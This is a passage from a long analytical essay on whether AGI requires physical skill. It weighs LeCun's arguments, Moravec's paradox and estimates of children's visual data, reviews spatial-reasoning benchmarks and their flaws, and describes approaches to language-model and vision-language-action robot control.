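*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), by Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, argues that intelligence doesn't require a body. It gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who, as Johnson describes, interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His paralysis did not make him less intelligent, so intelligence can't require movement.

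This counts against the claim that clumsiness proves stupidity, but it barely weakens LeCun's third premise. Hawking could see, and he grew up normally before he fell ill. He could presumably have told a visitor that a cup near the edge of a table was about to fall. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, not that it can develop without any experience of the world. LeCun doesn't insist on a body. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one might be enough.

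Physical skill isn't sufficient for AGI, even if it turns out to be necessary. Cats, which LeCun also mentioned in his reply to Musk, move through cluttered rooms better than any robot, but nobody calls them generally intelligent by human standards.

One person answered LeCun's post by pointing out that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". This is a fair correction to the figure of 20 hours, because a new driver has spent years judging the speed of moving things and already knows that a child may be running after a ball that rolls into the road. That experience explains why 20 hours are enough for the teenager. But 17 years contain only about 90,000 waking hours, so it doesn't explain why a billion hours of driving data, some 11,000 times as much, aren't enough for the machine.

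A better explanation may be that the hours contain different kinds of experience. Most recorded driving is uneventful, and recordings of a human driver don't show what would have happened if the driver had braked later. A child who pushes a cup off a table, by contrast, learns what a push does. LeCun himself describes infants in high chairs dropping toy after toy to see whether each one falls.

Another reply to LeCun's post was that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. This weakens the second premise, because these cars can drive. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) calls them much safer than human drivers. His comparison is also uneven, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice hasn't met level 5's standard of driving in all conditions either.

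But the taxis aren't evidence against his point about learning. According to the same essay, Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Because the industry took that long to produce a good driver, it has shown that machines can acquire the skill, but not that they acquire it efficiently. That difference is crucial under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but doesn't matter under a definition based on performance.

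### Is it the mind or the hands?

Suppose a robot drops a plate while clearing a table. It may not have understood that the plate would slip, or its fingers may have been too weak to hold it. If even the most intelligent system couldn't have held the plate with those fingers, the drop isn't evidence about the robot's intelligence.

The most direct check is to have a person operate the robot remotely (teleoperation), seeing only what its cameras show and feeling only what its sensors detect. Asking the AI to predict what each movement will do to the plate then distinguishes between two further possibilities.

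| Observation | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|
| A practised person also fails through the same robot | Hands, sensors or motors |
| The person succeeds, and the AI wrongly predicts what its movements will do | Understanding |
| The person succeeds, and the AI predicts correctly but still drops the plate | Turning knowledge into movement quickly enough |

The check isn't perfect. A skilled operator may find clever ways around bad hardware, and video delay may make a good robot look worse than it is. The AI's predictions also need to cover new objects and odd situations, since it may have memorised what happens to ordinary plates.

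Driving is a purer test of intelligence than housework. A person can drive nearly any car with the same steering and brakes that the computer uses, so the computer's failures can rarely be blamed on an inadequate body. A household robot's hands, however, may be far worse than a child's. Failures at driving should therefore count as stronger evidence against a machine's intelligence than failures at chores, but machines have also done better at driving.

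In 2024, Fridman asked LeCun whether a language model might know how to drive or fill a dishwasher but be unable to handle visual data. LeCun said no. He called adding vision to a language model a "hack" because developers had not trained such models to understand the world from video. His claim is about understanding, so tests of what newer models perceive and predict can settle it without waiting for better robot hands.

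### Moravec's paradox

LeCun connects his argument to an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now use "Moravec's paradox" for the broader rule that tasks hard for humans are easy for machines and vice versa.

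Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these extremely complex skills feel effortless to us. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In his view, it seems hard because we are bad at it, not because it is hard in itself.

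A skill's age is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI adds that the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that evolution kept improving it. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage if its companions are bad at it.

This explanation also affects LeCun's first premise. The eight-year-old who clears a table "with no prior training" was shaped by evolution, so a machine without that inheritance may need more data even if its learning method is just as good.

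*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the broader rule and that its familiar examples are selected. Researchers ignore many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, because they are dull. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and get little attention because nobody makes progress on them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

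A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Whether a task is hard for people then doesn't predict whether it is hard for machines. But if we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines. The paradox then looks like a law, even though the full list has no such pattern.

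The objection shows that Moravec's paradox can't predict which skills machines will learn next. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec wrote his book, but researchers lacked the right hardware. AI as Normal Technology therefore warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of robotics, because a similar breakthrough could happen there at any time.

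LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the paradox, however. He needs only particular failures by robots and a reason to think that they have a common cause. Those failures are real even if the paradox is a false pattern created by selecting examples.

### Four years of seeing against all the text on the internet

The reason he usually offers is a calculation. In 2024 he estimated that developers trained a large language model on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of two bytes each, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old, he said, has been awake for 16,000 hours, with the optic nerve carrying about 20 megabytes a second:

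16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The child had therefore received about 50 times as much data as the model, and LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observation and interaction, not from language.

By July 2026 his figures had changed. According to The Next Web, he told a conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. His estimate for text had risen fivefold and his estimate for vision had fallen tenfold, so the ratio of vision to text had dropped from 50 to 1 to 1 to 1. A child who takes in only as much data as the model is still remarkable, but the argument that text contains too little data is now much weaker.

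The visual estimate depends heavily on where it is measured along the path from eye to brain. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's intrinsic activity, gives figures for three points on that path. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes a calculation by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who multiplied the output of one light-sensitive cone cell by the six million cones in an eye. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a higher estimate for what leaves the retina. The last column converts each rate into a total over LeCun's 16,000 hours.

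| What one counts | Bits per second | Total by age four, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 72,000 |
| Output of the cones in one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 11,500 |
| Optic nerve (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1,150 |
| Vision (rate implied by LeCun's 2026 total) | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 100 |
| Signals leaving the retina (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*) | 10⁷ | 72 |
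| Signals leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7 |
| Signals entering the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 0.07 |

The child's data total is 720 times the internet's in the top row, but only about 1/1,400 of it in the bottom row. LeCun's newer figure is reasonable because it is close to one estimate of how much data leaves the eye. But in 2024 he said that his 10¹⁵ bytes had reached the visual cortex, and that is about 16,000 times the child's total in the bottom row.

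Even the right row wouldn't show how much the child had learned. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives gigabytes of repetitive data. LeCun accepts that visual data are redundant but says they contain a lot of information about how the world works. He has a point, because a learner depends on regularities and could learn nothing from pure static, which has no redundancy.

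Fridman raised the opposite concern about text, which people have already compressed. "Glass breaks when you drop it" takes fewer than 30 bytes and summarises many accidents. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate record of what we perceive, and that we do much of our physical thinking without it. Written instructions for tying a shoelace, for example, leave out most of what the fingers have to do.

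The number of bytes people receive is a poor measure of how much they learn, whether from language or from sight. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages that researchers compared. An hour's lecture would then contain about 18 kilobytes of language, while the sight of the lecturer, at 10⁷ bits a second, would deliver 4.5 gigabytes. That is about 250,000 times as much data, but the audience would not learn 250,000 times as much from it. Children born blind receive none of the visual data LeCun describes, yet they still learn to reason and to find their way around a house.

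Measuring only the information that people act on doesn't help either. Zheng and Meister estimate this rate at about 10 bits a second across many activities, though the figure is contested. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but moving the finger slightly differently does not. Yet controlling those movements is much of the difficulty for a robot learning to type.

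Training a model on what a child sees is a better test than counting bytes. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The model was given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it had to fill in the rest, which required inferring what had moved. The researchers could then test what it had learned about objects by shifting one small patch of an image and checking which other parts the model moved with it.

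The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, and close to 100% accurate on most types of question in a simple physics test, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves its support. A version trained on 132 hours from one child, less than 1% of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation, did about as well on most tasks.

The result supports LeCun's belief that a system can learn a good deal about the physical world by watching it. It also shows that, with the right method, some of this learning needs very little data, so the huge totals in his comparison may not matter. But V-JEPA2, which uses LeCun's preferred method of predicting an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels, did worse on the physics test than Aw and colleagues' own model when they trained it on the same children's videos. Their model predicts pixels, though it produces blurry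 images when the future is uncertain, as LeCun would expect.

However, the tests cover only brief moments. They don't check whether the model keeps track of an object once it is hidden, or require it to pick anything up. The eight-year-old's advantage in clearing a table may come mostly from skill at these longer, more active tasks.

### Which definitions make it matter

AGI needs physical skill if it must have every human capability, as LeCun's "human-level AI" must. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so it also seems to require physical skill, unless "any skill" implicitly excludes cooking and driving. OpenAI's charter requires it too if "most economically valuable work" includes enough manual work. These definitions describe what humanity can do rather than what every intelligent person can do, so Stephen Hawking's paralysis would be a poor counterexample.

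For Chollet, and for Legg and Hutter, physical skill is evidence of general intelligence, because a system that quickly learned to work in unfamiliar kitchens would show a kind of flexibility that no exam tests. Chen and colleagues reject physical skill as a requirement, but they should also treat it as evidence. They infer general intelligence from a system's achievements, and that inference would be weaker if the system could not predict what happens to a dropped plate, though not if it only had a weak gripper.

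Physical skill is irrelevant to definitions that cover only mental or computer-based work, such as Ethan Mollick's and, for the most part, the one proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is also irrelevant to the AGI threshold in the grid by Morris and colleagues. But mental work can still require knowledge of the physical world. An architect who works entirely on a screen, for example, has to know whether a door will hit the bath when it opens.

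## How well do AI models understand three-dimensional space?

Anyone can ask a model the architect's question about the door and the bath by showing it a photograph or video of the bathroom, without a robot. Researchers have built many tests of this kind, and the best scores have risen quickly since 2024. Models now estimate sizes about as well as people, but are much worse than people at working out how a room looks from another position. Some of their gains come from patterns in the questions rather than from the pictures.

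### What a camera discards

A camera records the direction that light came from but not how far it travelled. In the simplest kind, a pinhole camera, an object's height in the image is

x = fX/Z

where X is its real height, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the sensor (measured here in pixels). If f is 1,000 pixels, a 1-metre cupboard at 4 metres has an image height of 1,000 × 1/4, or 250 pixels. A 2-metre cupboard at 8 metres has an image height of 1,000 × 2/8, which is also 250 pixels. Nobody could tell them apart by height alone.

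Other cues can resolve the ambiguity:

- Familiar size: a drinks can is about 12 cm tall. If a can standing beside the cupboard is 30 pixels tall, both are 1,000 × 0.12/30, or 4 metres, away.
- Position on the floor: if a level camera is 1.5 metres above a flat floor, the cupboard's foot appears 375 pixels below the horizon at 4 metres and 188 pixels below it at 8 metres.
- Overlap: an object that hides part of another is nearer, though this gives only their order.
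- Movement: if the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the cupboard's image shifts by 25 pixels at 4 metres and by 12.5 at 8 metres.

A video from a moving camera can reveal a room's shape but not, by itself, its size. If the room, everything in it and the camera's movements were all twice as large, the video would be exactly the same. To work out the room's width in metres, a viewer also needs at least one known length, such as the height of a can in the room or the distance the camera moved.

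### How a model takes in a picture

A vision-language model is a language model with an extra component that converts images into a form it can process alongside words. This component typically cuts an image into square patches, perhaps 14 by 14 pixels each. It multiplies the 588 colour values in a patch (14 × 14 × 3) by learned weights to get a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position in the image. Further layers combine each patch with information from the others. The language model then processes the resulting tokens together with the tokens of the question.

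This procedure can easily lose information needed to understand space, though it doesn't rule out such an understanding. Estimating metric distance, meaning distance in real units, depends on small differences in the image. With the same camera, an object 1 metre tall is 125 pixels tall at 8 metres and about 118 at 8.5 metres, a difference of half a patch. The software may also resize the image without giving the model the focal length, and the captions that models learn from seldom give distances in metres.

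Changes of viewpoint cause a different problem, because the code attached to each patch gives its place in the picture, not in the room. When a camera turns right, everything in the picture slides left, and the model has to infer that the furniture stayed still. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) describes a typical mistake. After a video panned right from a bed to a window, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that a person who had walked from the door to the bed must turn right to face the window, when that person would have to turn left.

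Object permanence is the knowledge that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. When a sofa hides a bag in a video, a model has to use an earlier frame that shows the bag to keep track of it. A video of a room may have thousands of frames, but many models receive only 16 to 64 of them. If none of those frames shows the bag, the model has no visual evidence that it exists.

### Questions about a filmed room

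Yang and colleagues built a test called VSI-Bench from 288 videos of homes, offices, factories and other indoor spaces. It has more than 5,000 questions of eight types, including these:

- Distance: how far is the kettle from the suitcase? (1.8 metres)
- Size: how long is the sofa's longest side? (282 centimetres)
- Counting: how many bookshelves are in the room? (2)
- Direction: if I stand by the heater and face the cup, is the toilet on my left, on my right or behind me? (Left)
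- Route: a robot starts at the door and goes forward to the table. Which way must it turn to reach the power strip?

Numerical answers can earn partial credit. The scorer applies ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and awards a tenth of a mark for each one the answer falls within. An estimate of 2.2 metres for the kettle is 22% too high, so it falls within six of the ten tolerances and earns 0.6.

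People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. In 2024 the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45% on the full test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 34.0%, the same score as always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

Models' reported scores have since nearly reached human scores. Between September and November 2026, *SpatialSpeak* reported 73.0%, *DK-VLM* 74.3% and *SpatialMind* 72.3%. These scores come from fairly small models trained specially for spatial questions.

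But the human average is a misleading target because people are poor at some of the tasks. A model that scored 79% on every task would match the average while getting one direction question in five wrong, compared with about one in 24 for people.

Many of VSI-Bench's official answers were also wrong. *ReVSI* (2026) traces the errors to the 3D scans used to produce them. The scans had gaps and mislabelled objects, and some doors and windows had physically implausible heights. The researchers re-measured objects in 381 scenes by hand, rewrote the questions, and adjusted the answers to match the frames each model receives. *ReSTI* (2026) found similar faults in STI-Bench, another video test, including vague questions and wrong timestamps.

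The next table compares the human scores for each task from *Chain of Spatial Thoughts* (2026) with *ReVSI*'s results for Gemini 3 Pro on the old and new questions.

| Task | People, VSI-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro, VSI-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 94.3% | 45.3% | 60.1% |
| Distance in metres | 47.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| Object size | 60.4% | 73.0% | 79.3% |
| Room size | 45.9% | 47.4% | 51.9% |
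| Which object is nearest | 94.7% | 70.0% | 68.1% |
| Direction | 95.8% | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| Route | 95.8% | 65.3% | 56.4% |

Gemini does best on object size, where knowledge of ordinary furniture can help. Its higher distance score on ReVSI is partly due to the scoring, which allows larger absolute errors when the true distance is longer. On direction and route questions, the model scores about 30 points below people on VSI-Bench and does no better on the new questions.

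This pattern somewhat supports Yann LeCun's view that AI lacks a mental model of the physical world. Someone with a mental model of a room can easily answer questions about direction, even if they are bad at judging distances in metres. But Google has released stronger models since Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's 56% score on direction questions may understate what AI can do now.

### Hidden objects and robot scenes

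*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindCube, a more direct test of viewpoint change and object permanence. It has 21,154 multiple-choice questions about 3,268 photographs. In one example, a model sees a plant and its surroundings from several sides, and must infer that a tissue box and a bottle of hand sanitiser are behind the plant in a view that hides them.

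Random guessing scores about 32% on MindCube, and the best models scored just under 48%. GPT-5 scored 93% when the camera had only turned on the spot. When the camera had moved around a central object with others beside it, GPT-5 scored 34%, barely above chance for those questions. It could apparently combine pictures taken from a single position but not work out a layout from pictures taken from several positions.

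*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a specially trained model, SenseNova-SI, had reached 85.7% on MindCube, a spatial reasoning test, by 2026. People probably score about 94.5%. That is the top MindCube score in Wizwand's *spatial reasoning* ranking. It is unlabelled, but the ranking's top scores on two similar tests match the human results for those tests.

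Google DeepMind designed its test, ERQA, with robots in mind. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes 400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as where to grasp an object, where a movement will lead and whether a task is finished. More than a quarter of the questions involve several images. The model answers them without controlling anything. In February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental scored 48.3%, or 54.8% when told to reason step by step.

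BAAI, a Chinese research institute, lists later ERQA scores of 59.3% for GPT-5 and 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 57.3% for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ERQA+, a harder version that BAAI built, the score rose from 35.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the original test may have understated the improvement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims that a newer system has the highest ERQA accuracy among the models the company compared.

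Models have made much less progress on MMSI-Bench, whose questions require them to combine information from several images. People answer about 97% of the questions correctly. The best result in *S-Agent* (2026), which gives a model spatial tools without retraining it, is 46.4%.

| Test | People | Best early score | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 79% | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024) | 74% (DK-VLM, October 2026) |
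| MindCube | Probably 94.5% | 48% (DeepSeek-VL2-Small, 2025) | 86% (SenseNova-SI, 2026) |
| ERQA | – | 55% (Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, 2025) | 66% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MMSI-Bench | 97% | 40% (GPT-5, 2025) | 46% (S-Agent, June 2026) |

The largest gains are on VSI-Bench and MindCube, where the later scores come from models with special spatial training. They are smaller on ERQA and MMSI-Bench, where the later scores come from a general-purpose model and a model with added tools. The time between scores varies, so the table doesn't show exact rates of progress, but the larger gains among specially trained models raise the question of what that training teaches.

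### High scores without looking

A model can often answer a question about a picture without seeing the picture. Refrigerators vary little in height, so a model that guesses 1.8 metres will usually score well. Other shortcuts come from the way researchers generate questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that "2" was the correct answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions. With partial credit, always answering "2" would score 62% on counting, more than Gemini 3 Pro did.

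Researchers usually test whether a model relies on the pictures by giving it the questions without them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.3% on VSI-Bench this way, and the videos added only 13 points. GPT-4o scored 14.5% without the videos, well below what it would have earned by always giving the most common answer, and almost zero on counting. It presumably declined to guess, so its 19.5-point gain with the videos came partly from answering questions it had declined before.

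A blind test measures only how well a model can already guess. To measure how well a model could learn to guess, Brown and colleagues split a test's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four of them, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%, although it never saw a frame of video.

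Ordinary training can teach the same shortcuts. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions in VSI-Bench's style, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement did not depend on the videos. When they removed the 54% of benchmark questions that were easiest to guess, the trained model's advantage with the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left that advantage unchanged.

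ReVSI includes a stricter test. For a counting question, such as how many chairs a room contains, it deletes every frame that shows a chair, so the correct answer becomes zero.

| | Correct with the objects removed | Correct on a black screen |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| VLM-3R-7B (spatial training) | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Cambrian-S-7B (spatial training) | 1.1% | 0.0% |

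Cambrian-S, which scores 67.5% on the spatial benchmark VSI-Bench, reported objects every time it was asked to count them on a black screen. VSI-Bench leaves out objects that appear only once, and most spatial models learn from data built the same way, so their training may never have included a question whose answer was zero. The failure proves that these models will report objects that aren't there, though not that they are unable to recognize objects that are.

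GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always recognised that a black screen showed nothing. They made far more mistakes when shown a room without the objects, probably because a dining table suggests chairs.

Models differ similarly on questions about size. InternVL3.5-38B scored 70.2% on real videos and 48.6% on black ones, so it could get most of its score without visual evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 68.6% and 0.3% respectively. That is reassuring, but a model that doesn't guess when the video is black may still rely on typical sizes once it recognises an object such as a refrigerator.

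### Depth data, more practice and maps

Developers have tried to improve spatial reasoning by giving models depth information and training them on many more spatial questions. The ReVSI results show how much of the improvement remains when models are tested on better questions. Each row compares a model with the version its developers started from.

| Model | What its developers added | Gain on VSI-Bench | Gain on ReVSI |
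|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-3R-7B | A component that estimates 3D geometry | +24.6 points | +19.3 points |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B | A similar component and 820,000 training examples | +23.2 | +17.2 |
| VST-7B | Training on spatial questions | +32.6 | +13.8 |
| SpaceR-7B | Rewards for correct spatial answers | +5.8 | −3.4 |

The models with a geometry component kept about three-quarters of their gains, while VST kept less than half and SpaceR ended up worse than before. Four models are too few to prove that geometry was the reason, but VLM-3R's improvement is concentrated where a geometry component would be expected to help. Its distance score on ReVSI rose from 1.5% to 61.6%. Its route-planning score fell from 38.8% to 34.1%, so better depth information evidently isn't enough for a model to plan a route through a room.

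More training data of the same kind helped little. Increasing Spatial-MLLM's training set from 135,000 to 820,000 examples raised its score by 3.1 points on VSI-Bench and 0.4 on ReVSI. The newer DK-VLM, which builds geometry into its information about position, scored 74.3% on VSI-Bench but 58.3% on ReVSI.

Strong results on one test also don't always carry over to others. In *DK-VLM*'s comparison, Cambrian-S beats the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B by almost ten points on both VSI-Bench and MindCube but scores three points lower on MMSI-Bench. SenseNova-SI scores 85.7% on MindCube but only 43.3% on MMSI-Bench. Its developers saw signs that gains from extra data were levelling off, and suggest further progress may need a different approach. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) points out that tests described as measuring "spatial reasoning" differ considerably in their images, formats and the skills they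 require.

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the objects from a video of a room on a 10-by-10 grid. It got the distance between neighbouring objects right, to within one square, 64% of the time, but never did so for objects at opposite ends of the room. They concluded that the model represented the room as a series of small areas and did not combine them into a whole.

Even so, drawing the map helped. On questions about which object was nearest, Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 56% when it drew its own map first, and to 66% when the researchers supplied a correct one. A correct map on a finer 20-by-20 grid raised it to 78%. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the map marks only the centres of objects, while the questions concern their nearest edges.

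A smaller model couldn't use a map without reasoning about it. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a correct map in place of the photographs and asked for an immediate answer, its accuracy on MindCube fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. They then trained it to draw its own map and reason from it, which raised accuracy to 57.8%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 61.3%. The test questions were similar to the training questions, so these gains don't show that the model would map an unfamiliar building equally well.

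Software can also keep a map for the model. Leiphone's *从三维视觉到世界模型*, a review of the ECCV 2026 vision conference, describes WalkerBench, a test in which an agent must find its way through a city by sight, without GPS or street names. Models judged short stretches correctly but became disoriented on long routes. When software recorded each place, turn and landmark on a map, the average score of nine agents slightly more than doubled. As with Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the whole system performs better than the model alone, and users care mainly about how well the system performs.

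### Designing objects in code

Live Science reports that OpenAI launched Astra with demonstrations in which it wrote code for computer-aided design (CAD) programs, laid out circuit boards and turned 3D models into interactive environments like those in video games. OpenAI says Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, which tests whether a model can reconstruct 3D objects as CAD code.

Writing such code requires much less perception than answering questions about a filmed room. Suppose an engineer wants a bracket 60 mm wide, with an 8 mm hole centred 10 mm from one edge. The request gives every length, so Astra doesn't have to estimate depth from an image. It can calculate that 6 mm of metal will remain between the hole and the edge, and the CAD program will draw the part exactly. Reconstructing an object takes some perception, but a single part with regular faces is far simpler than a furnished room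 where objects block one another from view.

The program also does spatial calculations that the model would otherwise have to do itself. To rotate the bracket by 40 degrees, Astra writes one line of code, and the software calculates where every corner goes. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page describes a test in which models must work out the results of such rotations themselves, as well as folds and cross-sections. People score about 82%, and the models in the original study scored far lower.

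Models also do well on some tests of spatial logic. On the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. The models were especially reliable at reasoning about how things are connected and at satisfying several constraints at once. These skills are also much of what designing brackets and circuit boards requires.

CAD skill counts towards any definition of AGI based on economically useful work, but it is weak evidence that a model can perceive a room. If an architect gives Astra a bathroom's measurements and asks whether the door will hit the bath, simple geometry is enough to answer. With only a photograph, Astra must first estimate the width of the door and its distance from the bath, and a mistake of a few centimetres in either could reverse the answer.

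## How do machines learn to predict and act in the physical world?

A mistake of a few centimetres could reverse Astra's answer about the bathroom door, and a robot reaching for a cup has even less room for error. To pick up a cup it has never seen before, the robot has to find the cup, estimate its size and distance, choose where to grip it, move its hand there, and squeeze hard enough to lift the cup without breaking it. Developers are trying four main ways to build a machine that can do this.

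| Approach | What the model produces | How it would pick up the cup |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Plans, commands or computer code | It recognises the cup and tells the robot's existing software where to reach |
| Vision-language-action model | Short sequences of movements | It moves as human operators did when they picked up other cups |
| World model with a planner | Predictions of what each movement would lead to | It compares many possible movements and makes the one with the best predicted result |
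| Video or 3D generator | A video or a 3D scene, sometimes with movements | It generates a video of a hand lifting the cup and follows it, or supplies a simulated cup for practice |

### General language models that give orders

A language model such as GPT-6 produces text, so engineers connect it to a robot through a list of commands. The model receives a camera image, reasons about what to do, and picks a command such as "drive forward 0.2 metres" or writes a short program that combines several. The robot's software turns the command or program into motor movements, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The model needs no robot training, because the text and pictures it was trained on already show what a cup is and how people hold one.

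Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, presented the best-known example on 22 October 2026, a video of its G1 robot painting, washing its brushes, playing board games and finding its way through unfamiliar rooms under the control of GPT-6. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said his team had only written prompts and had done no training or coding, according to World Journal's *除了整理房間…姚明：機器人打球會假動作？* (2026).

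This is the company's own account, and the videos don't show how often the robot fails. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* reports, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that Unitree did not specify how consistently its robots could repeat the feats in unfamiliar places. In November, Unitree again showed recordings at a trade fair in Shanghai but gave no live demonstration, according to Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*.

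Stanford University's Movement Lab provides some support from outside the company. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* describes how the lab connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree robot and had it clean a kitchen it had never seen. The robot also fetched an object it remembered after a vague request. The lab says the robot did both tasks without "additional policy learning", where a policy is the rule that turns observations into movements. It is unclear from that wording how much the robot's existing movement skills contributed.

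Wang admits the system is weak at physical contact. He says picking up something the size of a chess piece is easy, but fitting small parts together is still hard. Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026) reports that the success rate of grasping can fall markedly on unfamiliar objects. In Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026), Wang describes a robot that seems to have almost grasped an object, but "that final small margin of error, it cannot correct".

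A robot with one camera can misjudge the distance to an unfamiliar cup if it assumes the wrong size. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the cup appears 160 pixels wide. If the model assumes an ordinary 8-centimetre cup, it will place the cup 1,000 × 8/160, or 50 centimetres, away. If the cup is really 9 centimetres wide, it is about 56 centimetres away, and the robot's fingers will close before they reach it. A second camera or a touch sensor could reveal the mistake, but the robot would still have to use that information to make a small, accurate correction.

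Planning is difficult as well as contact, as a test without grasping shows. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of a small wheeled robot with no arms and asked them to deliver butter. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. They attempted each of six tasks five times. One task was to work out which of several packages probably contained the butter.

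Three people operated the same robot through a web page, with the same commands and no advance knowledge of the building or the tasks, and succeeded 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. The robot's wheels and camera can't explain the gap, because people did well with them. The order of the top two models means little, because Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and Claude in 11.

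In one task, the robot had to notice that the person waiting for the butter had moved from the place marked on the map, and ask where they were. Every model failed every time. In another, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models did this in 10% of runs on average, compared with 67% for people. Grok 4, for example, announced a delivery and went back to its charger six seconds later.

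The models also planned routes badly, often choosing points in a straight line to the target and ignoring walls. Claude turned back and forth to get a better view of the correct bag, lost sight of it and wrote, "I'm lost!" Robotics training didn't obviously help. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has such training, scored 27%, although its speed suggests that Google built it on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

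All these models date from 2025, and their successors are much better at reasoning. The navigation in the Unitree and Stanford demonstrations suggests that planning has improved too, but only a repeat of the test could show by how much.

### Vision-language-action models that imitate people

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots. People made many of these recordings by teleoperation. Each training example contains the images, the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints and the movement that the operator made next. In its simplest form, training reduces this error:

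error = average of |model's movement − operator's movement|

The trained model outputs a short sequence of movements, perhaps a second or two long, and the robot carries it out before the model outputs another. With the unfamiliar cup, the robot makes a movement like those operators made with similar cups. It doesn't have to calculate the cup's width or predict what will happen if its fingers slip.

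The earlier training on words and pictures helps the model recognise what an instruction refers to. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. A VLA can recognise the singer from its internet training data and use a pushing or carrying movement from its robot data. But it can't untie a shoelace if nothing in the robot data shows the necessary movements.

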